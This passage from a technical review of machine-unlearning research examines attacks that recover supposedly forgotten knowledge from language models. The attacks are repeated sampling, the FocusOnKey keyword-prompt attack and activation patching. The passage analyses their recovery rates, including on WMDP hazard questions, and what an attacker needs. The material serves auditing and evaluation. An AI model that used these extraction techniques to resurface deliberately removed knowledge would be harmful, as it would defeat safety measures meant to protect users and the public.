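In the earlier example, the right song title has a probability of 40 percent and a wrong one 45 percent, so five draws produce the right title at least once 92 percent of the time. An answer with a probability of 1 percent appears at least once in five draws only about 5 percent of the time, and in a hundred draws about 63 percent.

This method can often recover a long answer, even though the answer's probability is a product of many factors. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) showed why with an example in which greedy decoding consistently avoided the first token of the forgotten answer. Once a random draw happened to produce that token, the model assigned much higher probability to the tokens that followed, so one lucky draw was enough.

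Scholten and colleagues tried sampling on a Llama-2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They counted an answer as a leak if it contained the relevant keyword. Greedy decoding suggested that the model had forgotten everything, while sampling brought up correct answers. To express the risk, they calculated an upper limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. If $S$ of $n$ answers leaked, the limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ is the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of a beta distribution:

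$$M_{bin}=B(1-\alpha;\,S+1,\,n-S)$$

For 38 percent of the questions, this limit was above 10 percent. The actual share of leaked answers could still be below 10 percent for those questions, because the limit is by design higher than the observed share, and much higher when there are few draws. With no leaks in 28 draws, it is still about 10 percent at 95 percent confidence; with none in 1,024, the number they drew for single TOFU questions, it is 0.3 percent. The TOFU results are clearer evidence for their main point. Pairs of unlearned models with identical scores under greedy decoding gave very different spreads of sampled answers, a real difference that the greedy score didn't show.

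Reisizadeh and colleagues found that leakage rose sharply with the number of draws for nearly all the methods they tested on TOFU, News and WMDP. One News question was about the new number of the Polish bus route 666 to Hel. Three unlearned models produced irrelevant text under greedy decoding, but each gave the correct answer, "669", at least once in 64 draws. The retrained model also gave "669" at least once in 64 draws, although it had never seen the article.

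Zhang and colleagues don't say how many draws they allowed the sampling attack. Qian and colleagues allowed five in a 2026 follow-up, at a temperature of 0.8, which makes unlikely tokens somewhat rarer than their probabilities imply. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, they compared five draws with what may have been dozens of prompts.

### The recovery rates

The recovery rate is the percentage of forgotten answers that an attack brings back. An answer counts as forgotten only if the original model got the question right and the unlearned model got it wrong. The table lists the rate for sampling first, then for FocusOnKey.

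| Unlearning method | News: sampling | News: FocusOnKey | Books: sampling | Books: FocusOnKey | WMDP: sampling | WMDP: FocusOnKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent + ordinary loss | 12.8 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 42.9 | 33.3 | 60.3 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 25.8 | 38.7 | 5.0 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 49.3 |
| NPO + ordinary loss | 53.8 | 73.1 | 8.8 | 26.5 | 9.4 | 48.6 |
| NPO + KL | 39.1 | 69.2 | 7.7 | 28.2 | 36.3 | 39.6 |
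| Task vector | 66.7 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 41.0 | 65.2 |
| RMU | 4.8 | 9.5 | 3.6 | 14.3 | 41.9 | 63.4 |
| Average | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 54.4 |

(The averages are the paper's. The six News figures for FocusOnKey actually average 50.3. For NPO with the KL term on News, the paper also prints a gain of 30.5 points, which would fit a recovery rate of 69.6 better than the printed 69.2.)

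FocusOnKey did better than sampling in all eighteen comparisons. Its average was 2.0 times that of sampling on Books, 1.7 times on WMDP and 1.5 times on News, so the paper's claim that it recovers nearly twice as much is right only for Books.

Recovery varied more between unlearning methods than between attacks. On News, FocusOnKey recovered 83.3 percent of what task vectors had suppressed, but only 9.5 percent of what RMU had suppressed. RMU was also the most resistant method on Books, at 14.3 percent, but its recovery rate on WMDP was 63.4 percent. Guessing among four choices may account for some of the WMDP recovery, so the News and Books results are better evidence.

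At these rates, the attack fails to recover most of the forgotten Books answers and about half of the News answers. The information may still be in the model, since another prompt might recover it. But the results support only a limited claim, that knowledge is easy to recover with a prompt after some unlearning methods, mainly NPO and task vectors on News.

Zhang and colleagues consider the greedy decoding results the most telling. Sampling can produce an answer even when the model gives it a low probability. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, so when it produces the answer, the new prompt must have made the answer's tokens the most probable. This is a fair point, but its strength depends on how probable the answer was before. If the right song title already had a probability of 40 percent and a wrong one had 45, almost any change to the prompt could reverse their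 order. The high sampling rates for NPO and task vectors on News suggest that many answers were roughly that close.

On Books, at least 15.4 percent of the forgotten answers, averaged over the methods, were recovered by FocusOnKey but not by sampling. This minimum is the difference between the two attacks' recovery rates, since the paper doesn't report how much their recovered answers overlap. More sampling might also have recovered some of the answers that only FocusOnKey found.

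### How many questions the rates rest on

Zhang and colleagues used three models but give no item counts or breakdown by model. Some counts can be inferred from the percentages. For RMU on News, 4.8 and 9.5 percent fit 1 and 2 questions out of 21. For gradient ascent with the ordinary loss, 12.8 and 27.7 percent fit 6 and 13 out of 47. Most of the other News and Books figures also fit denominators between about 20 and 50.

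These question counts are guesses, but we can check them against the focus table, because its "forgotten" columns should cover the same questions. For NPO with the KL term on Books, the recovery rates fit 3 and 11 out of 39, and the focus figure of 33.3 percent fits 13 out of 39. The task-vector recovery rates on Books, 33.3 and 50.0 percent, could come from as few as six questions, but the focus figure of 27.8 percent suggests 18. In nearly every case, the two tables fit the same denominator or denominators that differ by one. The exception is RMU on News, where the focus figure of 56.9 percent cannot come from 21 questions but would fit 29 out of 51, so the attack may have covered only some of the forgotten questions.

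Adding the retained questions, estimated in the same way, suggests that the original model answered about 43 Books questions and a little over 60 News questions correctly. These totals are plausible for question sets of 100 pairs, the number that *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025) gives for this benchmark. They also suggest that each column comes from a single model, since pooling results from all three should give larger totals.

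With so few questions, one more or one fewer recovery can change a rate by several points. Two recoveries out of 21 give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1 to 30 percent. The task-vector result on News is probably 10 out of 12, which gives an interval of about 52 to 98 percent. These intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the methods is likely real. Smaller differences, such as the one between NPO with the KL term and gradient ascent with the KL term on Books, could easily be chance.

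The counts also explain why task vectors look so weak. In the MUSE experiments, this method hardly reduced what a model knew about the News articles. If the model forgot only a dozen answers, then probably either it was already unsure of them or the method had made other answers only slightly more likely, so a new prompt could easily bring them back. The average gives these few answers the same weight as the 47 questions that gradient ascent with the ordinary loss made the model forget. Weighting by the inferred counts lowers the News average from 51 to about 45 percent.

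Recovery rates also don't show how many correct answers a model can still give in total. With the ordinary loss on News, NPO seems to have left 37 answers intact, and FocusOnKey recovered another 19. The total of 56 is about nine tenths of what the original model got right. For gradient ascent, the corresponding total is 29 (16 plus 13), a little under half. For someone worried about what a released model can still be made to output, these totals matter more than the recovery rate alone.

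### What the attacker needs

Only the last step of the attack is black-box, meaning that the attacker sees only the model's inputs and outputs. In that step, the attacker just types prompts into the unlearned model, but the earlier steps require much more. Zhang and colleagues still call their setting black-box, as does *KUDA* (2026), a paper by another team that rebuilt the attack to test its own unlearning method.

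| Requirement | Auditor working with the developer | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Key tokens | Finds them with the original model | Must guess them or use some other model |
| Log-probability of a given answer | Available | Available for open models, rarely for closed ones |
| The right answer | Comes with the forget set | Usually missing |
| Repeated questions to the unlearned model | Possible | Possible |

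The biggest obstacle is that UnPact has to run on the original model, and closed models often don't supply the probabilities it needs. An outsider who does have the original model doesn't need the attack, because that model will answer the question.

An outsider could guess the key words instead. "Germany" and "Saturday" are obvious guesses for the question about the nuclear plants, but few people would think of "in" and "ards" for the one about the Israeli strike. Zhang and colleagues did not test guessed words or key tokens taken from a different model, so their recovery rates apply only to an attacker who has the original model's list.

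It is hard to tell whether the attack has worked without already knowing the answer. Different subsets can produce different answers, and in the experiment GPT-4o-mini picked out the correct one by comparing them with the reference answer. Someone who didn't know which song won the contest would have several titles and no way to choose between them without looking up the winner, which would make the model unnecessary. This problem doesn't arise for information that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a list of thirty possible passwords is nearly as useful to a thief as the right one, because the thief can try them all. Sampling also leaves the attacker to identify the right answer, but it requires neither the original model nor log-probabilities.

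As published, FocusOnKey is therefore a tool for auditors. A developer has everything on the list and can use the method to check whether a model still holds answers that ordinary testing missed. The published rates are much weaker evidence of what an outsider could extract.

### Recovery against collapse

A developer whose model fails such an audit could continue the unlearning training for longer. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of this in their longer training runs. At each of five checkpoints, they measured the recovery rate and the "destructive rate", the extent to which the model gives irrelevant or nonsensical answers. They plotted the two rates against each other, so an ideal method would sit at the origin, where both are zero.

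No method achieved both a low recovery rate and a low destructive rate. NPO with the KL term began with a high recovery rate and ended with a high destructive rate, though one checkpoint in between did moderately well on both. RMU was less prone to collapse, but further training barely lowered its recovery rate. A boundary drawn through the checkpoints closest to the origin, where both rates are zero, still lay well away from it. The paper calls this the dilemma of unlearning, in which a method either leaves the knowledge recoverable or wrecks the model.

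Some of this trade-off comes from how the two rates are calculated. A model that answers every prompt with a row of dots has a recovery rate of zero, even if its weights still contain the facts. A falling recovery rate late in training may therefore reflect this collapse rather than a loss of the facts. The recovery rate also covers different questions at each checkpoint. Early on, it covers only the few answers the model has forgotten, perhaps the ones that are easiest to remove and restore, and later it covers many more. Tracking the same questions throughout training would separate these effects.

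It is also unclear which questions the destructive rate covers. If they come from the forget set, answering "28 July 2023" when asked who chairs a committee would count as destruction, even if the model still works well on everything else. A high rate on unrelated questions would be much more serious, because the model would have lost abilities nobody wanted to remove.

The origin is too strict a target. Even a retrained model gets some forget-set questions right, and new prompts would give it more chances, so its recovery rate would probably be above zero. The right target is the point where a retrained model would fall on the same plot. Zhang and colleagues don't show that point, so we don't know how far current methods are from successful unlearning.

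## Did the attack hold up in later tests, including on methods that reduce attention on purpose?

The 2025 recovery rates came from one team and small sets of questions. In 2026, Qian and colleagues, all five of whom had worked on the 2025 study, ran FocusOnKey again on new questions, and this time it recovered fewer answers than sampling did. They also tried it on an unlearning method that trains a model to give less attention to the important words. If repeating key words works by reversing a loss of attention, that method should be the easiest to undo.

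### The Leak-Resistant Unlearning benchmark

The benchmark requires a forgotten fact to stay out of reach both when someone asks about it indirectly and when someone attacks the model. Qian and colleagues tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Four of them (gradient ascent, NPO, task vectors and RMU) were also in the 2025 study. The two new ones are Attention-Shifting and PALU (prefix-aware localized unlearning), which evens out the scores of the model's top candidate tokens at the points where a sensitive answer begins.

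The questions come from the Harry Potter material in Books and from MQuAKE, a collection of Wikidata facts. A single-hop question asks for one fact, such as the country of which Louis Joseph was a citizen. A multi-hop question requires at least two facts. For example, finding the continent where he held citizenship takes two steps, from Louis Joseph to France, which the question doesn't name, and from France to Europe. GPT-4o wrote the multi-hop questions in six logical forms, including elimination (it is A or B, and it isn't A, so it is B) and applying a general rule to a particular case. Each form has 500 questions for MQuAKE and 50 for Books.

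Forget quality is the share of a model's original accuracy that unlearning removed:

$$\mathrm{FQ}=1-\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{unlearned model})}{\mathrm{Acc}(\text{original model})}$$

Forget quality is 0 if accuracy hasn't changed, 100 percent if the unlearned model gets everything wrong, and negative if accuracy has gone up. Llama, for example, originally answered 82.9 percent of the single-hop MQuAKE questions correctly. Gradient ascent reached a forget quality of 72.0 percent, which means accuracy fell to about 23 percent.

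The recovery rate is again the share of forgotten answers that an attack brings back, as judged by a language model. The judge was instructed to accept any response that contained the correct answer, so a list of guesses could pass.

The sampling attack succeeded if any of its five draws gave the correct answer. FocusOnKey, according to the paper's settings, had a single greedy trial. (A third attack, quantization, stores the model's weights at lower precision. It changes the model and not the prompt, so the table below omits it.)

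### Behind sampling this time

These are the recovery rates for single-hop questions, in percent.

| Unlearning method | Llama-3.1-8B: sampling | Llama-3.1-8B: FocusOnKey | Qwen3-14B: sampling | Qwen3-14B: FocusOnKey | Qwen3-32B: sampling | Qwen3-32B: FocusOnKey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 42.4 | 51.9 | 18.0 | 8.6 | 82.6 | 95.0 |
| NPO | 49.2 | 30.9 | 29.8 | 25.3 | 39.0 | 34.1 |
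| Task vector | 32.6 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.9 | 32.5 | 29.9 |
| RMU | 73.5 | 59.2 | 32.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| PALU | 4.0 | 0.9 | 51.8 | 41.2 | 30.3 | 18.5 |
| Attention-Shifting | 78.1 | 78.9 | 96.0 | 90.9 | 90.8 | 0.0 |
| Average | 46.6 | 39.1 | 40.6 | 36.4 | 51.5 | 34.4 |

(The averages are calculated from the rows above. The paper doesn't label the dataset, but the figures match what its text reports for MQuAKE.)

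In 2025, FocusOnKey beat sampling in all eighteen comparisons, averaging about 45 percent against 27. Here it wins five of eighteen, two of them by a point or less, and averages 36.6 percent against 46.2. On the multi-hop questions, it also wins five of eighteen and averages 39.7 percent against 50.6. Qian and colleagues don't comment on the reversal.

Much of the gap comes from one result, the 0.0 for Attention-Shifting on Qwen3-32B. Without it, the single-hop averages are 38.8 and 43.6 percent. So the 2026 results are stronger evidence that FocusOnKey has no general advantage over sampling than that it is much worse.

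Recovery rates for the same unlearning method also vary widely between models. FocusOnKey recovered 8.6 percent of what gradient ascent had made Qwen3-14B forget and 95.0 percent of what it had made Qwen3-32B forget, so a single recovery rate for gradient ascent would mean very little.

Sampling varies in much the same way, recovering 18.0 percent in the first of those cases and 82.6 percent in the second. Across the single-hop table, the correlation between the two attacks' recovery rates is 0.95 without the 0.0 cell and 0.69 with it. The 2025 rates give 0.91. This counts somewhat against the idea that repeating key words repairs a specific fault, because repetition should then do far better than sampling against the methods that cause the fault, and no better against the rest. A simpler explanation is that both attacks succeed where unlearning has left the right answer among the model's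 most likely answers. But these are correlations between averages, so the two attacks may still be recovering answers to different questions.

Qian and colleagues put more weight on the multi-hop results. FocusOnKey recovered a larger share of multi-hop than of single-hop questions in twelve of the eighteen cases, and sampling did so in fourteen. They infer that unlearning suppresses the direct route to a fact but leaves the underlying relations intact. That may be right, but some multi-hop questions are also easier to guess. A model that had lost Louis Joseph's citizenship could still guess "Europe", because there are few continents and the name sounds French. The original models also got only 61 to 66 percent of the multi-hop questions right, so they may have been less confident in those answers even before unlearning. Testing a model that had never learned the facts would show how much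 guessing contributes, but the benchmark doesn't include one.

### Why the results changed

The most obvious difference is the number of attempts. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tried subsets of the key tokens, which could take dozens of prompts per question. If the 2026 attack used only one prompt per question, its recovery rate should be lower for that reason alone.

It isn't certain that the attack held up. The 2026 settings define success for FocusOnKey as at least one correct answer, the same wording as for the five random draws. For quantization, they define it simply as a correct answer. "One trial" could therefore mean one greedy answer for each of several subsets, in which case the number of attempts wouldn't explain the drop. Qian and colleagues don't say which key tokens a prompt named.

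If FocusOnKey did have only one attempt, it held up better than the averages suggest. Suppose every forgotten question had the same probability $p$ of coming back in one random draw. Five draws recovered 46.2 percent, so

$$1-(1-p)^5=0.462,$$

which gives $p\approx 0.12$. Real questions differ, and that pushes the average for a single draw above 12 percent, because extra draws are wasted on the easy ones. It can't be higher than 46.2 percent. One keyword prompt, at 36.6 percent, may therefore beat one random draw comfortably or lose to it. The 2025 comparison probably favoured FocusOnKey, and this one may favour sampling.

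The choice of models appears to explain less. Qian and colleagues dropped Llama-2-7B and added Qwen3-32B, but on the two models and four methods that both papers tested, FocusOnKey still does worse than sampling, at about 30 percent versus 37 percent, and does better in only three of eight comparisons. However, the question counts behind the 2025 rates suggest that each column came from a single model, and Zhang and colleagues attribute their News example about the German power plants to Llama-2-7B. If that model produced most of the 2025 rates, the two sets of results hardly overlap.

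The datasets also test different kinds of facts. The models learned the News articles, which were recent, in a short round of extra training. MQuAKE asks about well-known people and places that appear many times in a model's original training data. Many of its questions also have only a few plausible answers. Five sampled answers can cover several countries, while greedy decoding gives only one. This should help sampling more than FocusOnKey.

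Finally, the unlearning differed between the two studies. The 2025 study added a retain-set term to both gradient ascent and NPO, which the 2026 paper doesn't mention for either. Qian and colleagues also tuned each method separately for each model, because a learning rate that worked on one model could badly damage another. Excluding RMU and Attention-Shifting, which needed higher rates, the highest learning rate was still 75 times the lowest. Gradient ascent on Qwen3-14B may therefore be quite a different treatment from gradient ascent on Qwen3-32B, which would partly explain the gap between 8.6 and 95.0 percent.

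So many things changed at once that it is impossible to tell which change made FocusOnKey lose its lead. Rerunning the 2025 questions with equal numbers of attempts would be an easy way to find out.

### Training attention away from the facts

After unlearning, many models replace the forgotten fact with an invented one. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, tried to make the model leave the fact out instead. Their method, Attention-Shifting, reduces the attention the model pays to the words that carry the fact.

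The method first scores each token of the forget-set text. It masks the token and measures how much less certain the model becomes, using the entropy $\phi$ of its prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many options:

$$I(t_i)=\phi\big(P(y\mid x_{-i})\big)-\phi\big(P(y\mid x)\big)$$

(The paper has the two terms in the opposite order, but it describes tokens that add certainty as scoring high, which requires this order.) Tokens that score above a threshold count as important.

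Next, it takes the original model's attention weights and calculates what they should become. If $a_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to token $j$, the target is

$$\hat a_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_{k}a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for important tokens and 0 for the rest, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the cut. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1 again, so what the important tokens lose goes to the others.

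Suppose an attention head processing the question "Who owns Beats Music?" gives "Beats" 50 percent of its weight, "Music" 20 percent, and the other three tokens 10 percent each. If "Beats" and "Music" are the important tokens and $\lambda=0.8$, their target weights are 23 and 9 percent, and the target for each of the other tokens is 23 percent. The combined weight on the two words that identify the company falls from 70 percent to 32 percent.

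Training then moves the attention weights $A_{l,h}$ of every layer $l$ and head $h$ towards these targets on the forget set. On retain-set text $x'$ it does the opposite, towards targets $A^{\mathrm{rein}}$ that strengthen attention to the important tokens:

$$\min_{\theta}\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_F}\sum_{l,h}\mathrm{KL}\big(A_{l,h}(x;\theta)\,\|\,A^{\mathrm{sup}}_{l,h}\big)+(1-w)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_R}\sum_{l,h}\mathrm{KL}\big(A^{\mathrm{rein}}_{l,h}\,\|\,A_{l,h}(x';\theta)\big)$$

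Here $A^{\mathrm{sup}}$ contains the reduced weights $\hat a_{ij}$, and $w$ sets the balance between forgetting and keeping. Training changes only $\theta$, about 12 million parameters in small adapters attached to the attention layers. The rest of the model is frozen, including the feed-forward layers that hold much of its factual knowledge.

Unlike methods that reduce attention on purpose, *KUDA* updates only feed-forward weights and leaves attention weights unchanged, because its developers found that changing attention did more general damage to the model.

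Attention-Shifting is therefore close to an ideal test of the focus hypothesis, because it leaves the stored content in place and acts on attention directly. It also picks its tokens much as unPact does, by removing each one and observing the effect, so it should suppress mostly the same words that FocusOnKey repeats. Repetition might help by raising those words' combined share of attention. If the prompt in the example contained "Beats" and "Music" twice, each time at the reduced weight, their share would go back up from 32 to 48 percent, ignoring the other words of the added instruction.

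### What repetition did to Attention-Shifting

The prediction was correct on the two smaller models. FocusOnKey recovered 78.9 percent of the forgotten single-hop answers on Llama and 90.9 percent on Qwen3-14B, more than for any other unlearning method on either model. It recovered none of them on Qwen3-32B.

The two successes are less impressive because sampling, which doesn't repeat any words, also recovered more from Attention-Shifting than from any other method on all three models. The answers were evidently easy to recover even without repetition. This is consistent with the hypothesis, since reduced attention would weaken the right answer but could leave it as the second most likely. But the high FocusOnKey rates don't show that repeating the key words had any special effect.

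Llama is a poor test in any case, because Attention-Shifting barely worked on it. Forget quality on single-hop questions was 5.8 percent, meaning accuracy fell from 82.9 to about 78 percent. On multi-hop questions that apply a general rule, forget quality was −54.8 percent, so the model answered many more of them correctly after "unlearning" than before.

The 78.9 percent rate doesn't seem to rest on a handful of questions, because the rates for the three attacks on this model (78.1, 78.9 and, for quantization, 55.9 percent) can't all come from the same set of fewer than 247 questions. The problem is that the method removes so little, and, as with task vectors in 2025, the answers it removes are probably the ones the model was least sure of.

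(The forget-quality figures need some caution themselves. For PALU on Llama, the paper's text gives 93.0 percent, while its table has 21.0 for single-hop questions and nothing above 80.6 for any type.)

Qwen3-14B is the best case for the hypothesis. A method aimed at attention lowered its accuracy from 82.5 to about 36 percent, a forget quality of 56.5 percent, and FocusOnKey's reminder of the key words recovered nine in ten of the lost answers. There is no fair comparison with sampling, though. Five draws recovered 96.0 percent, and by the same calculation as before, a single draw would have recovered between 47 and 96 percent. The keyword prompt may have recovered almost twice as many answers as one random draw, or slightly fewer.

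Qwen3-32B is the strangest case. Its forget quality was 16.1 percent, and sampling recovered 90.8 percent of the forgotten answers. FocusOnKey recovered none of them, and none of the multi-hop answers. The 90.8 percent figure requires at least 65 questions, so bad luck can't explain this result. Quantization, which also uses greedy decoding, recovered 0.0 percent of single-hop answers and 4.0 percent of multi-hop answers.

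On this model, both greedy attacks failed almost completely, while random draws nearly always succeeded. Perhaps the model's most probable first token prevented a correct answer on these questions, for instance by ending the answer at once, and no added sentence changed that. The judge marked empty answers as wrong. Repeated random draws would eventually select a different token and reach the right answer. A technical fault in the greedy runs would produce the same numbers, and Qian and colleagues don't discuss these results. If the result is genuine, it counts against the simple version of the hypothesis, because the method had reduced attention and the answers were still in the model, yet repeating the key words did not recover them.

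Another limitation is that Qian and colleagues don't report the attention weights of their Attention-Shifting models. Tan and colleagues had developed the method on Llama-2 and the older GPT-Neo models. Because the results are so uneven, it would help to know whether attention to the key tokens fell in all three newer models.

### Flattening attention everywhere

Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need for Unlearning*, weaken attention without picking out particular tokens. A transformer computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights with a function called softmax. Attention Smoothing divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$ first:

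$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V;\tau)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The products of the queries $Q$ and keys $K$ are the scores, $V$ holds the vectors that attention adds up, and $d$ is the length of a key. At $\tau=1$ nothing changes. As $\tau$ rises, the weights even out. If $a_i$ is a token's score, $\alpha_i$ its weight, and $\bar a$ the average score under the current weights, then

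$$\frac{\partial\alpha_i}{\partial\tau}=\frac{\alpha_i}{\tau^2}\,(\bar a-a_i),$$

so tokens with above-average scores lose weight and the others gain. At $\tau=2.3$, the value that Zare Zade and colleagues used for TOFU, the attention in the Beats Music example would go from 50, 20 and three times 10 percent to about 32, 21 and three times 16. "Beats" loses a good deal of its weight, but unlike under Attention-Shifting, it still gets the most.

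The smoothed model has the same weights as the original and differs only in temperature. When Zare Zade and colleagues raised the temperature, the log-probability of the words that carried the facts in TOFU answers fell much more steeply than that of words such as "is" and "the". Flattening attention is therefore enough to make a model fail to recall facts while it still writes grammatical sentences. This makes the focus hypothesis possible, but it is not evidence that gradient ascent or NPO works this way.

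Most of the effect came from layers 3 to 8. This is earlier than one might expect from Geva and colleagues' work on factual recall, which found that attention extracts the answer from the subject in later layers. Smoothing may mainly prevent an earlier step, in which the model puts the subject together.

They also offer a proof that some range of temperatures removes facts while preserving fluency. The proof assumes that factual words depend on sharply focused attention and that function words don't. Even under that assumption, the range exists only if the model loses facts at a lower temperature than it loses fluency. The proof doesn't establish this, so the experiments are stronger evidence.

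The smoothed model isn't the finished product, because it would be just as forgetful about everything else. Zare Zade and colleagues use it as a teacher. They train the original model to give the same output probabilities as the smoothed one on the forget set:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_F}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t};\theta_\tau)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t};\theta)\big)\right]$$

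The full loss adds one of the usual retain-set terms. The trained model runs at the normal temperature, and no term in the loss refers to its attention, so it can match the teacher's outputs by changing any of its trainable weights. In the WMDP experiments, where the model matched the teacher's hidden states instead, training updated only the feed-forward parts of layers 5 to 7 and left the weights that compute attention unchanged. Despite its name, Attention Smoothing may therefore produce models that attend to the key words as much as before and forget in some other way. Zare Zade and colleagues don't report how the trained models' attention changed.

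This makes it a less direct test of the hypothesis than Attention-Shifting, and nobody has run that test yet. The paper compares forgetting and general usefulness on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, but does not test whether sampling, keyword prompts, further training or quantization can recover the forgotten knowledge. Its results suggest that an attack would recover some. On the News questions, the version with the KL term scored 46.8 on forget-set material, compared with 32.8 for a retrained model, so it still revealed too much even without an attack. After the largest TOFU forgetting task, it gave the tokens of the correct answers an average probability of about 13 percent, compared with about 1 percent for another method that trains the model towards maximum uncertainty. Part of that 13 percent comes from ordinary words that any fluent answer would contain, and only an attack could show how much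 of the rest comes from the forgotten facts.

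## Does attention change inside the unlearned model?

Prompt attacks show what an unlearned model can still produce, but not which part of it changed during unlearning. To find out, Hong and colleagues put a piece of the original model back into the unlearned one and measured how much of the old output returned. They used this method to test the three failures they had distinguished: the model doesn't use the question words, its memory doesn't respond, or the content is lost.

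### Putting back one piece at a time

Hong and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B. For each model, they chose ten concepts it knew well, such as Harry Potter and Star Wars for LLaMA, and eBay and diabetes for OLMo. They collected 6,000 passages per concept from OLMo's pretraining data and from a public replica of LLaMA's. They then made the models unlearn the passages using two methods, gradient ascent with a KL term and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on better and worse answers and which NPO adapts.

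They then ran the original model on a question, recorded its internal states, and copied some of them into the unlearned model's run on the same question. Researchers call this activation patching. Hong and colleagues patched five neighbouring layers at a time and moved this window through the network. They tried three restorations:

- They copied the feed-forward coefficients $m_i$, which set how strongly each value vector counts.
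- They restored the value vectors $v_i$. These are weights, so they came from the original model's parameters and not from one of its runs.
- They copied the attention outputs, the vectors that the attention layers add to the hidden states.

To measure the effect, they compared logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If $L$ stands for the original model's logits, $L^{*}$ for the unlearned model's and $L^{*o}$ for the unlearned model's after a restoration, the Knowledge Recovery Score is

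$$\mathrm{KRS}=1-\frac{\overline{\mathrm{MSE}}(L^{*o},L)}{\overline{\mathrm{MSE}}(L^{*},L)}$$

where $\overline{\mathrm{MSE}}$ is the mean squared error, averaged over ten questions per concept and the next 30 tokens of each answer. A score of 0 means that the restoration brought the logits no closer to the original, and 1 means that they match it. Because the errors are squared, the score looks more generous than the remaining gap. At 0.8, the typical error is still about 45 percent of what it was, and at 0.3 it is still 84 percent.

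| What was restored | Score with the other parts free to respond | Score with the other parts held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 to 0.4 | about 0.08 (LLaMA) and 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Attention outputs and coefficients | above 0.9 at the peak | not tested |

The last column comes from a stricter version of the experiment. Correcting the attention output in one layer also changes the input to later feed-forward layers, so their coefficients may recover as a side effect. When Hong and colleagues held the coefficients and value vectors at their unlearned settings, most of the benefit of restoring attention disappeared. Restoring the coefficients worked about as well as before.

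This is hard to reconcile with the idea that unlearning only reduces attention to the key words. If a change in attention were the whole cause, restoring attention should bring back nearly everything, including the coefficients that depend on it, but it brought back less than half by this score. The idea could still be right, because each window covered only five layers. Attention might have changed a little in every layer, and Hong and colleagues don't report restoring it in all layers at once.

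They also conclude that the coefficients in the last layers carry most of the unlearning effect. But the damage may have begun earlier, because these coefficients depend on everything the model has computed up to that point, and an error in any earlier layer could make them wrong.

### What the recovery score measures

The Knowledge Recovery Score compares the logits of every token in the vocabulary at 30 positions, which include many ordinary words, rather than counting correct answers. Adding the same number to every logit increases the squared error but leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so undoing such a shift would raise the score without recovering any fact.

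This matters because unlearning changed the models' general behaviour too. In a second experiment, Hong and colleagues unlearned the same concepts with four methods (DPO, gradient ascent with KL, and NPO with and without KL) and compared the models' answers before and after. The test included 50 questions per concept on other subjects, such as Shakespeare's birthplace or the signs of the zodiac. As training went on, the answers to both the target questions and the unrelated ones drifted away from the original answers.

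Some of the 0.8 may therefore come from undoing a general change in how the model writes. Patching the same layers on the unrelated questions would show how much. If the score rose as much there, the 0.8 would be weak evidence about the forgotten concepts in particular. Hong and colleagues don't report that comparison.

### Whether the patch brings the answer with it

A second difficulty is that the patched attention outputs and coefficients come from the original model, which could still give the answer. If they already contain the answer, patching them in would restore it even in a model that had lost the fact completely.

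Dinh, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval in Transformers*, showed how much an attention layer's inputs can carry. In ordinary models that had not undergone unlearning, they took pairs of prompts with the same structure but different answers and swapped parts of the attention computation between them. (The keys and values here belong to the attention layers, where keys help set the weights and values are what the layer adds up. They are separate from those of the feed-forward memory.)

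Swapping only the attention values made the models give the other prompt's answer at least half the time, and about 90 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-14B. Swapping only the keys rarely did this. Instead, the models mostly failed to answer, and their accuracy fell to between 30 and 40 percent. Swapping both gave the other prompt's answer every time, which is less surprising because the model was then processing most of the other prompt. So the values carry much of the content. Because an attention output is a weighted sum of values, copying an output from the original model can bring in the content along with any restored "focus".

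In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden state copied from one model can supply a fact missing from another. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all the fictional authors in TOFU and another, the retrained model, on all but 5 percent of them. Given a question about a missing author and the correct answer up to some point, the retrained model predicted the next token correctly 61 percent of the time, presumably because many of those tokens are ordinary words. When Kim and colleagues replaced its hidden state at the last position with the first model's state from the same layer, it predicted every token correctly, although it had not been trained on those facts.

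The layer from which this worked varied widely between tokens. A transplant near the end of the network is almost bound to succeed, because the hidden state there is nearly the output. The same applies to Hong and colleagues' best result, which came from the last two or three layers. By then the original model has usually determined its answer, and its coefficients indicate which tokens to favour. The comparison isn't exact, because Kim and colleagues replaced the whole hidden state and Hong and colleagues replaced only some of what the layers add to it, but it gives good reason to doubt that a high recovery score means the unlearned model still had the fact.

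The remedy is to apply the same patch to a retrained model and measure how much the patch recovers. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) includes such a comparison in its score. Hong and colleagues had no retrained models because the concepts they studied had been learned during pretraining.

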